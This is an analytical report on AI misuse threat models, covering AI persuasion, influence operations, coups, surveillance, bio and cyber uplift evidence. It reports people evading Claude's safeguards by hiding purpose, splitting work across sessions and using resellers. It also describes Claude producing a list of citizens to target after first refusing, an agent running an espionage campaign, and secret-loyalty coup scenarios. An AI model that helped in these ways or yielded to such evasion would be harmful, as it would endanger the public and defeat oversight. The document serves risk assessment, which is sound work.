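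The best evidence that models can persuade comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In their experiments, AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations matter because they show a change in behavior, while someone who moves a few points on an opinion scale may never act on the new opinion.

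The result still falls some way short of Google's threshold. The importance of "three times as effective" depends on how many people the canvassers persuaded. If they persuaded two in a hundred, the AI would have persuaded about six. A donation is also a single decision with a modest cost, whereas the threshold concerns substantial changes in high-stakes settings, such as whether people accept an election result. The experiment makes it credible that a model can out-argue skilled people, which is the first part of the threat model, but it doesn't show that an attacker could get millions of people to talk to the model.

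Real influence operations have struggled with that second part. Anthropic describes nine operations that used Claude to spread political messages while hiding who was behind them. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories, from content confined to one community on one platform up to the widest public impact. Of the eight operations it rated, one was in category one, three were in category two, three were in category three and one was in category four.

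A French advertising agency ran one of the operations in category two. It used about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little observable response from real people.

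The operation in category four already had an audience because its Russian-speaking operator, based in the Central African Republic, used Claude to write daily material for an established radio station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded the station in 2017. Local news outlets and channels on the messaging service Telegram spread the material further. In the operation Anthropic did not rate, staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude as an editor, and some of their text aired. Anthropic found that content had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it.

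Writing was not the main bottleneck for most of these actors, so being able to produce text easily was not enough for them to cause harm. This conclusion is tentative because Anthropic chose the most notable cases, stopped several before they could build an audience, and can't see what happens to text after it leaves Claude. Reach is also a poor measure of influence, since a small operation aimed at the right few hundred people might matter more than a large one that everybody ignores.

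Two cases are closer to what Google's threshold describes, because the model talked to people directly. A network linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 invented personas on its dating apps, where users had to pay to keep talking. In two weeks the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Both schemes relied on lying about who was speaking as well as on skilled argument, so they don't show how persuasive the model would be if people knew what it was.

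Google argues that manipulation does harm more slowly than the other risk domains it considers, which gives society time to defend itself. Platforms can remove fake accounts, journalists can expose a campaign, and people can learn to distrust strangers who flatter them. Defenses like these would not help much against a virus that is already spreading. Google therefore concludes that the danger from manipulation does not justify protecting a model's weights with security measures that would greatly slow innovation.

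The argument is convincing for a public campaign that runs for years, but weaker when there is a deadline. Russian state media spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025, and a correction that arrived after the vote could not have changed the result. Private conversations are also harder to defend against than public posts, because no journalist or rival politician sees them. In the French agency's case, Anthropic found signs of coordination when several sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A thousand conversations, each written for one person, would leave no such public trace.

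### Seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a very different threat actor, who may be a head of state, a military commander or the leadership of an AI company. Such actors don't need to steal a model or get around its safeguards if they already control both, as they may.

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and they can refuse, leak the plan or stay at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work, which would remove the check that their consent provides. The harm in this threat model would be rule by a small group that no longer needed the population's support.

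"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that armies and ministries then adopt without knowing. Or a few people could have sole access to the AI systems most capable at planning, weapons design and cyber attack. The proposed protections therefore limit leaders as well as customers. They include rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems among several institutions.

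Google is much less worried about misuse by insiders, because it considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now. Its judgement covers only weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, so it does not directly answer Davidson and his co-authors. It is reasonable for an ordinary employee, since a researcher who wanted help with a pathogen would have to pass a background check, obtain access and avoid being noticed by colleagues.

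These controls do much less against leaders. Background checks end at hiring, and senior executives may decide who has access. If the head of a company asked engineers to remove a model's refusals for a confidential project, the access controls would probably record an authorised request. Companies need other safeguards against this, such as a board, an outside auditor or employees who can report the project to someone independent.

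Meta does more about this than run background checks. It promises confidential reporting, protection from retaliation, and summaries of internal risks for the authorities where appropriate. But employees' reports ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, so an employee who suspected the Chief AI Officer would have good reason to hesitate before reporting.

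The case for treating seizure of power as a catastrophic risk also has weaknesses. The scenario depends on AI systems much more capable and more widely trusted than today's, and a coup would still require physical control of places and people. A rival company or ministry with an equally strong model could resist. The threat is also very hard to test, because no laboratory exercise can show whether an army would obey. Under OpenAI's criteria, that difficulty alone could keep seizure of power off the list, even though the harm would be severe and hard to reverse.

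There is already small-scale evidence that AI can replace people whose cooperation a state once needed, which is the central mechanism. Anthropic reports that one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The operator had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. This was not a coup, but the government got the system it wanted without a full team of engineers, one of whom might have objected to removing the requirement.

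### Fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons

The Mali system affects more people than most terrorist attacks, yet it would not count as a catastrophic risk under most definitions. Surveillance harms people gradually, through arrests, threats and fear, and it is hard to trace a particular death to a database. Governments watched their citizens long before they had language models, so the harm may fail the "net new" test. It also fits California's definition poorly, because the law covers only harm from a single incident.

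That reasoning is strongest where a model only speeds up existing work. One Chinese operation, for example, used Claude to process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and turn them into briefings on dissidents and other supposed threats. The reasoning is less convincing where a model makes surveillance possible for an office that couldn't otherwise afford it, because the state can then watch many more people for the same money, even if the practice itself is old. Anthropic says that a Chinese religious affairs unit that once needed many teams of analysts is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

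Safeguards were also uneven in these cases. In one Chinese operation, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". In Iran, it refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of the software the profiling needed. Anthropic's usage policy bans all of this, so the dispute is only about which rules should cover surveillance.

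Fraud usually isn't classed as catastrophic because it consists of many small losses. The dating apps took money from thousands of people, but no single loss was a catastrophe. Meta, however, lists mass fraud as one of its three catastrophic cyber outcomes. In its scenario, AI finds the scam's victims, talks to them for weeks, runs tens of thousands of fake accounts and launders the proceeds, with little human work.

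Meta has good reason to worry about total losses, since a scheme that took $1,000 from each of two million people would steal $2 billion. But the scenario fits poorly with Meta's own criteria, because the losses would build up over months and banks or courts could return some of the money. Meta has either stretched its requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, or decided that the total matters more. If the total matters more, it is hard to see why Meta's list should exclude slow political manipulation.

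Lack of knowledge is seldom the only obstacle to building conventional weapons, which explains their absence from misuse threat models better than the number of deaths does. A single conventional attack can pass California's threshold of 50 deaths. But a missile also needs an engine, fuel, explosives and a test site, and groups that have these usually have engineers too. Anthropic describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four that involved developing weapons, the actors already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and used Claude mainly for software.

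The Yemeni group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another set of missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to check the code. The safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Claude sped up the software work, but Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

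In a Russian case, a small team, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. A small language model on board was meant to choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. This case is harder to dismiss because drones are cheap and easy to buy, so software may be a much larger part of the obstacle than it is for a ballistic missile.

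Meta lists drone swarms as an emerging risk that it can't yet measure well enough to set a threshold. In its sample scenario, an AI system lets someone injure or kill people with commercial drones much more easily than human operators could. Meta suggests starting with a modest test, such as whether a model can fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house. California's law might already cover such an attack if the swarm killed more than 50 people without meaningful human supervision.

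## How much do models help with biological and chemical weapons?

Most developers put biological weapons first on their lists of misuse risks because a contagious pathogen multiplies and spreads by itself, so a small group could in principle kill a very large number of people. Lack of expertise has also been one of the main obstacles to making these weapons, and a model might supply that expertise. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that past attempts often failed because the people involved lacked the right expertise.

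Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). A software company can send out a fix for a security flaw within days, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and then has to reach billions of people.

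Chemical weapons are usually grouped with biological ones, but chemicals don't reproduce, so an attacker needs more of a chemical to harm more people. There is much less public evidence about how models help with chemical weapons, and most of the studies below concern biology.

Biological attacks have been very rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the biological training and resources. Amodei fears that a capable model would give that training to people who already have the motive.

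### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document of test results published with the model in September, defines two threat models, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

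The two groups need different help. A science graduate with a grudge needs a patient tutor who can explain what thousands of specialists already know and notice beginners' mistakes. A state laboratory has such specialists, but may not have any of the few people in the world who can tell which of twenty untested ideas is worth two years of work.

Anthropic treats all its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies matching safeguards, because it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model has crossed this threshold. With these safeguards in place, it considers the catastrophic risk low but not negligible. Anthropic (2026) reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, released in September and October. Anthropic now assumes that even Haiku 5.5, the smallest of these and a fast model meant for routine work, has an ability it once associated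 with its best models.

No recent Claude model has reached CB-2, according to Anthropic. That conclusion is more contested, and it depends on different evidence.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Active Site. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off.

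The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus used in gene therapy. Participants received a goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instruction in how to do the tasks. They could try as often as they liked.

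Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). There was no sign that the models helped people finish.

The trial is only weak evidence that models didn't help, however, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculated afterwards that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

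Hong and colleagues therefore ran another analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task unaided, about 28 would complete it with a model, with an interval from about 15 to 52. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, it makes a very large average effect, such as a tenfold increase, unlikely for the models and people they tested.

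Models helped most clearly with growing cells. Participants with models succeeded more often (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent of the others) and finished about six days sooner. They also got further through the tasks overall, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A real attacker who got that far might finish with a few more months of work.

Some differences between the trial and a real attack made participants more likely to succeed, and others made them less likely to. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately, so participants had an easier job than someone starting from nothing. But participants could work only during their four-hour sessions, had only four hours of training in using models, and had no strong reason to keep going after a failure. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case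 estimate of what a frontier model could do.

### What it can show about later models

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Whether the result still holds for models released a year later depends partly on why people failed. A more accurate chatbot would help little if they lacked manual skill, but could help a lot if they failed because of bad advice from the chatbots.

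Bad advice was clearly part of it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later studied the participants' conversations and also found that models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. They concluded that a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier.

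The cell-growing task supports this. More than half of the novices managed it without any AI. Experts had expected it to be hard because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a colleague in the lab. Many more of the novices failed to assemble DNA. That task depended on choosing the right components, and the models often chose the wrong ones.

An estimate of 1.4 times is therefore probably too low for late-2026 models, though nobody knows by how much. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October.

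### What models know

For later models, the public evidence on novices comes mostly from computer-based tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, has 322 questions, which typically describe a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the most likely problem. The test is meant to cover practical knowledge that people can't easily find by searching.

Virologists with doctorates averaged 22 per cent on test questions in their own areas. In 2025, o3 scored 44 per cent, according to TIME. By early 2026, the newest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. Scores have hardly changed in recent months, so the test may no longer detect improvements.

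These scores measure how well a model answers well-written questions. A novice first has to notice what matters in a failed experiment and describe it. In a study led by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the data company Scale AI, novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28 per cent. That beat the experts but was only about half of what recent models scored alone, so the novices seem to have missed much of the help the models could give. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that the study covered only work done on a computer.

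The gap offers some protection, but it may not last, because people are getting used to working with models. A user who copied the model's answers would do better than one who overruled them. Some models also give users information they hadn't thought to ask for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told The New York Times that it suggested further steps towards a hypothetical attack without prompting, according to SFist. But his account concerns planning, and a plan can impress an expert even if no one is able to carry it out.

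Anthropic's other automated tests for CB-1 include two long virology tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another test, a model must design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that sell DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

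### Could a model replace a leading specialist?

To test for CB-2, Anthropic asked experts in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, and none of the experts gave it a 4.

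Anthropic bases its conclusion largely on the faults these reviewers found. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. Its plans were too optimistic, and it mentioned the obstacles only when challenged. It also got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, which an expert would notice but a less skilled user might not. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 has much the same weaknesses.

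Another exercise in the same system card suggests the opposite. Anthropic asked five teams to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team had a biologist and someone skilled at using models, and two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

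This comes fairly close to the substitution that CB-2 describes, and it suggests that models can already replace a good deal of specialist knowledge when the user is a trained biologist. The result is inconclusive because the teams worked on paper for 16 hours, and an ordinary plant pathologist is much easier to find than the few world-leading specialists in CB-2's definition.

The automated tests give little reassurance either. In one, models had to predict how well unfamiliar pieces of genetic material would work, and then design better ones. Mythos 5.1 outperformed three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants at design and nine-tenths at prediction. Anthropic treats such results as necessary for a weapons capability but far from sufficient, so the case that the model is below CB-2 depends heavily on the opinions of human reviewers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude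 Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, examines this dependence. Anthropic's three chemists disagreed widely, which makes their opinions a shaky basis for a judgement about chemical weapons.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold from covering models that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors to covering only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

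The new wording matters in practice. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such a model would probably have crossed a threshold of significant help. Anthropic judged that it fell short of CB-2 under the new definition, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

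The new definition is defensible, because almost any good research assistant helps a weapons team to some extent. Anthropic also restricted biology on Fable 5 more tightly than its conclusion required. But a model can now be classed as below CB-2 even if it would substantially help a state programme, and readers who remember the old wording could easily miss this.

Specialized models, as well as general-purpose ones, affect the risk of new weapons. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times. These viruses are harmless to people and may be useful in medicine, but the work shows that skilled teams can use AI to create working new viruses if they have a laboratory to test the designs.

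### Five cases from real use

Tests can't show whether anyone wants this help. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believes no other company has published evidence of this kind. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions involved. It says the users were working scientists and does not accuse them of intending harm.

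In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's operator was back within days and sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' models. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

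In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical, covering data analysis and study planning. Planning studies seems like more than clerical work, though these models couldn't do expert-level biology.

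A third user, one of more than a dozen customers of a reseller, had the much stronger Opus 5 write a whole grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The model took about an hour and supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The filters didn't stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to make one more dangerous.

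The remaining two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a collection of animal venoms and a system for designing related molecules. The stated goal was new painkillers, but some of the molecules in the project could also cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters mostly let this work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from getting known weapons.

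Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to contribute to a biological attack. It also searched a month of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published evidence doesn't establish that any of these people were developing weapons, though Weber may know things that Anthropic left out.

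It might be impossible to tell from a chat record whether research is meant for a weapon. Research that reveals how a virus could become more dangerous can also help doctors recognise a dangerous strain early, so people with either purpose can ask identical questions. Hiding the work is suspicious, but a scientist in a country without access to Claude has to hide their location to use it. Even an honest researcher might be wrong about the purpose of their work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

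This complicates the definition of misuse, which depends on somebody intending harm. In a state programme, the person who intends harm may be an official who has never opened an account. Anthropic responds by relying less on inferring intent from conversations and by offering its models' strongest biology abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

All five cases resemble the expert threat model more than the novice one. The users had training and institutional support, so the cases provide almost no evidence about whether a chatbot could make an amateur dangerous.

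### Is physical skill still the obstacle?

Sceptics reply that information alone is not enough to build a weapon. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that models help substantially with early research and planning, but most of the later work is physical and requires equipment, materials and practical skill. Every step also has to succeed, so a project with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, has less than a 1 per cent chance of success overall.

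Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. People in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. This fits the idea that laboratory work is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

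Olvera's arithmetic also implies that a model's help would compound if an attacker had it at every step. Raising each of the seven chances from 50 to 70 per cent, or 1.4 times, would raise the overall chance from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Help with only three steps would raise it to about 2 per cent. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, but its estimate of about 1.3 times for the whole core sequence is very uncertain. The calculation also assumes one try at each step, whereas a patient attacker can repeat a failed experiment.

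The sceptics' case is strongest for a lone novice who has no laboratory. It is much weaker for a trained biologist with a grievance, and hardly applies to a state, which already has the facilities, materials and skilled staff. Governments can also make materials harder to obtain, whatever happens to models. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

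Developers mostly don't claim to have proved the sceptics wrong. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company now says it can't give that assurance for its current models.

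SFist reports that the same three companies have also said the alarming answers Relman and other experts obtained reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. That claim is hard to reconcile with the precautions. It is also a weak defence, because public information scattered over hundreds of papers may be useless to a novice until a model gathers and explains it. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that Anthropic's own tests found Fable 5 could offer a would-be weapon maker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

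"We can't rule it out" is an easy standard to meet when the evidence is so thin, and precautions also block some researchers who are working on vaccines and drugs. A larger trial would help. If about 7 per cent of novices succeed unaided, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their trial ended in August 2025 and they published it the following February, by which time companies had released stronger models.

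## How much do models help cyber attackers?

Cyber attackers don't need a laboratory, so they mostly avoid the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon. A model connected to the right tools can also carry out much of an attack itself. There is more evidence about cyber misuse than biological misuse, because people already use models to break into real networks.

A model can let unskilled people carry out attacks that only experts could manage before, and it can let experts attack many more targets in the same time. Suppose ten skilled gangs each break into one company a month, while a thousand unskilled gangs try and fail. The number of break-ins doubles to twenty a month if a model either brings one in a hundred of the unskilled gangs up to the experts' level or lets each skilled gang break into two companies a month.

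Most developers' thresholds cover some version of both, but they are better suited to judging a single attacker than many. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), it is still an open question how to weigh helping many novices against helping one actor mount a very large attack. A test of a few novices could easily miss the change in the example, because 99 in 100 of the unskilled gangs still fail.

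### When a cyber attack becomes a catastrophe

Many cyber attacks steal data or money. An attack becomes catastrophic when it stops things people depend on in so many places, or for so long, that people die or whole industries stall. A hospital that loses its computers for an afternoon can work on paper and send urgent cases elsewhere, but if every hospital in the region loses them for a month, there is nowhere to send those patients.

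The Forum suggests that developers study disasters such as the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, which spread through companies in many countries in 2017. Both programs copied themselves from machine to machine, so their makers didn't have to attack each victim separately.

OpenAI's High level includes models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, so it partly reflects the number of victims. The Critical level also depends on how well defended the targets are. A model reaches it by exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended targets, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on them when given only a general goal. A group with a Critical model might be able to attack a bank, a water company and an electricity supplier in the same week, even if all three follow good security practice.

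Google's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds at severe scale. Testers can check OpenAI's conditions with the model and a set of target systems. Applying Google's threshold also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and what they would do with it. Google's threshold is closer to what matters, but outsiders would find the resulting judgement harder to check.

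OpenAI rated several earlier models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and in September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

### What models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

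AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 that The Decoder had reported earlier. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference between three and six. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment, so it is more relevant to attacks on infrastructure.

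Both ranges were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. These estimates are becoming less reliable because AISI is running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every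 time.

Tests on real systems, which the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, show a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

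AISI published the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, but not how to do it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

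These results are strong evidence for the second part of OpenAI's Critical definition, because the models devised new methods against a hardened target when given a general goal. They are weaker evidence of how the models would perform against real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and no security staff were watching. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected areas without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

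In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the test does not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. He says it is also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its results a minimum, since a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might improve them.

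### How much time a model saves an expert

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A demonstration by Hacktron, a small security company, gives a rough idea of the help an expert might get.

In late July 2026, three Hacktron researchers in India tried to break into the accounts of people who used OpenAI's community forum. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they used Claude Opus 4.8 to find flaws in the forum's software, which another company supplies, but couldn't get the model to turn the flaws into a working attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the team could enter the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees.

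Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimates that he would have needed two to three months to do this alone and without Claude. The team took less than three days. That is at least 20 to 30 times faster, but it compares one person with three. Three people working for three days put in nine days of work, so the saving in labour is closer to seven to ten times. Pedhapati's estimate is also a guess, because he never did the work by hand. He thinks newer models could reduce the time to less than a day.

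The overnight change is better evidence than the estimate. The same team attacked the same target and failed with one model, then succeeded with the next, so differences in skill can't explain the result. But this is only one case, and the team may have had a better idea of what to try on the second day.

Hacktron was looking for weaknesses for OpenAI to fix, and OpenAI fixed them, so this wasn't misuse. A criminal with the same experience could have read private conversations and reached email accounts connected to ChatGPT. The demonstration doesn't show what a beginner could do, because Pedhapati is a veteran who has also helped hack Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams.

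### What attackers have done with Claude

The most detailed public accounts of misuse come from Anthropic. Among attacks that people directed, one of the most serious is an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic calls the suspected state-sponsored group behind it GTG-1002.

The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to publicly available security-testing tools. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Claude then explored networks, broke into systems, moved between them and decided along the way which data to collect. The group's most important contribution was the software that let Claude carry out these stages as one operation. The group gained access to government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The paper describes spying but no sabotage.

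Guru and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users prepared for attacks with Claude's help, and 560 of them (67 per cent) used it to help develop malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered, so in most cases people still had to do the work inside the victim's network themselves.

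The study gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the observed or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their sample can't show this because it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Since the scores count potential harm, they don't show how many attacks succeeded or how much harm victims suffered.

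An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the other parts of the score, which somewhat supports the worry about unskilled attackers. But a high score means the activity looked worrying, and a beginner's activity can look worrying even if they never get into a network.

In September 2026, Anthropic described several more recent operations. The five below show the range of attackers.

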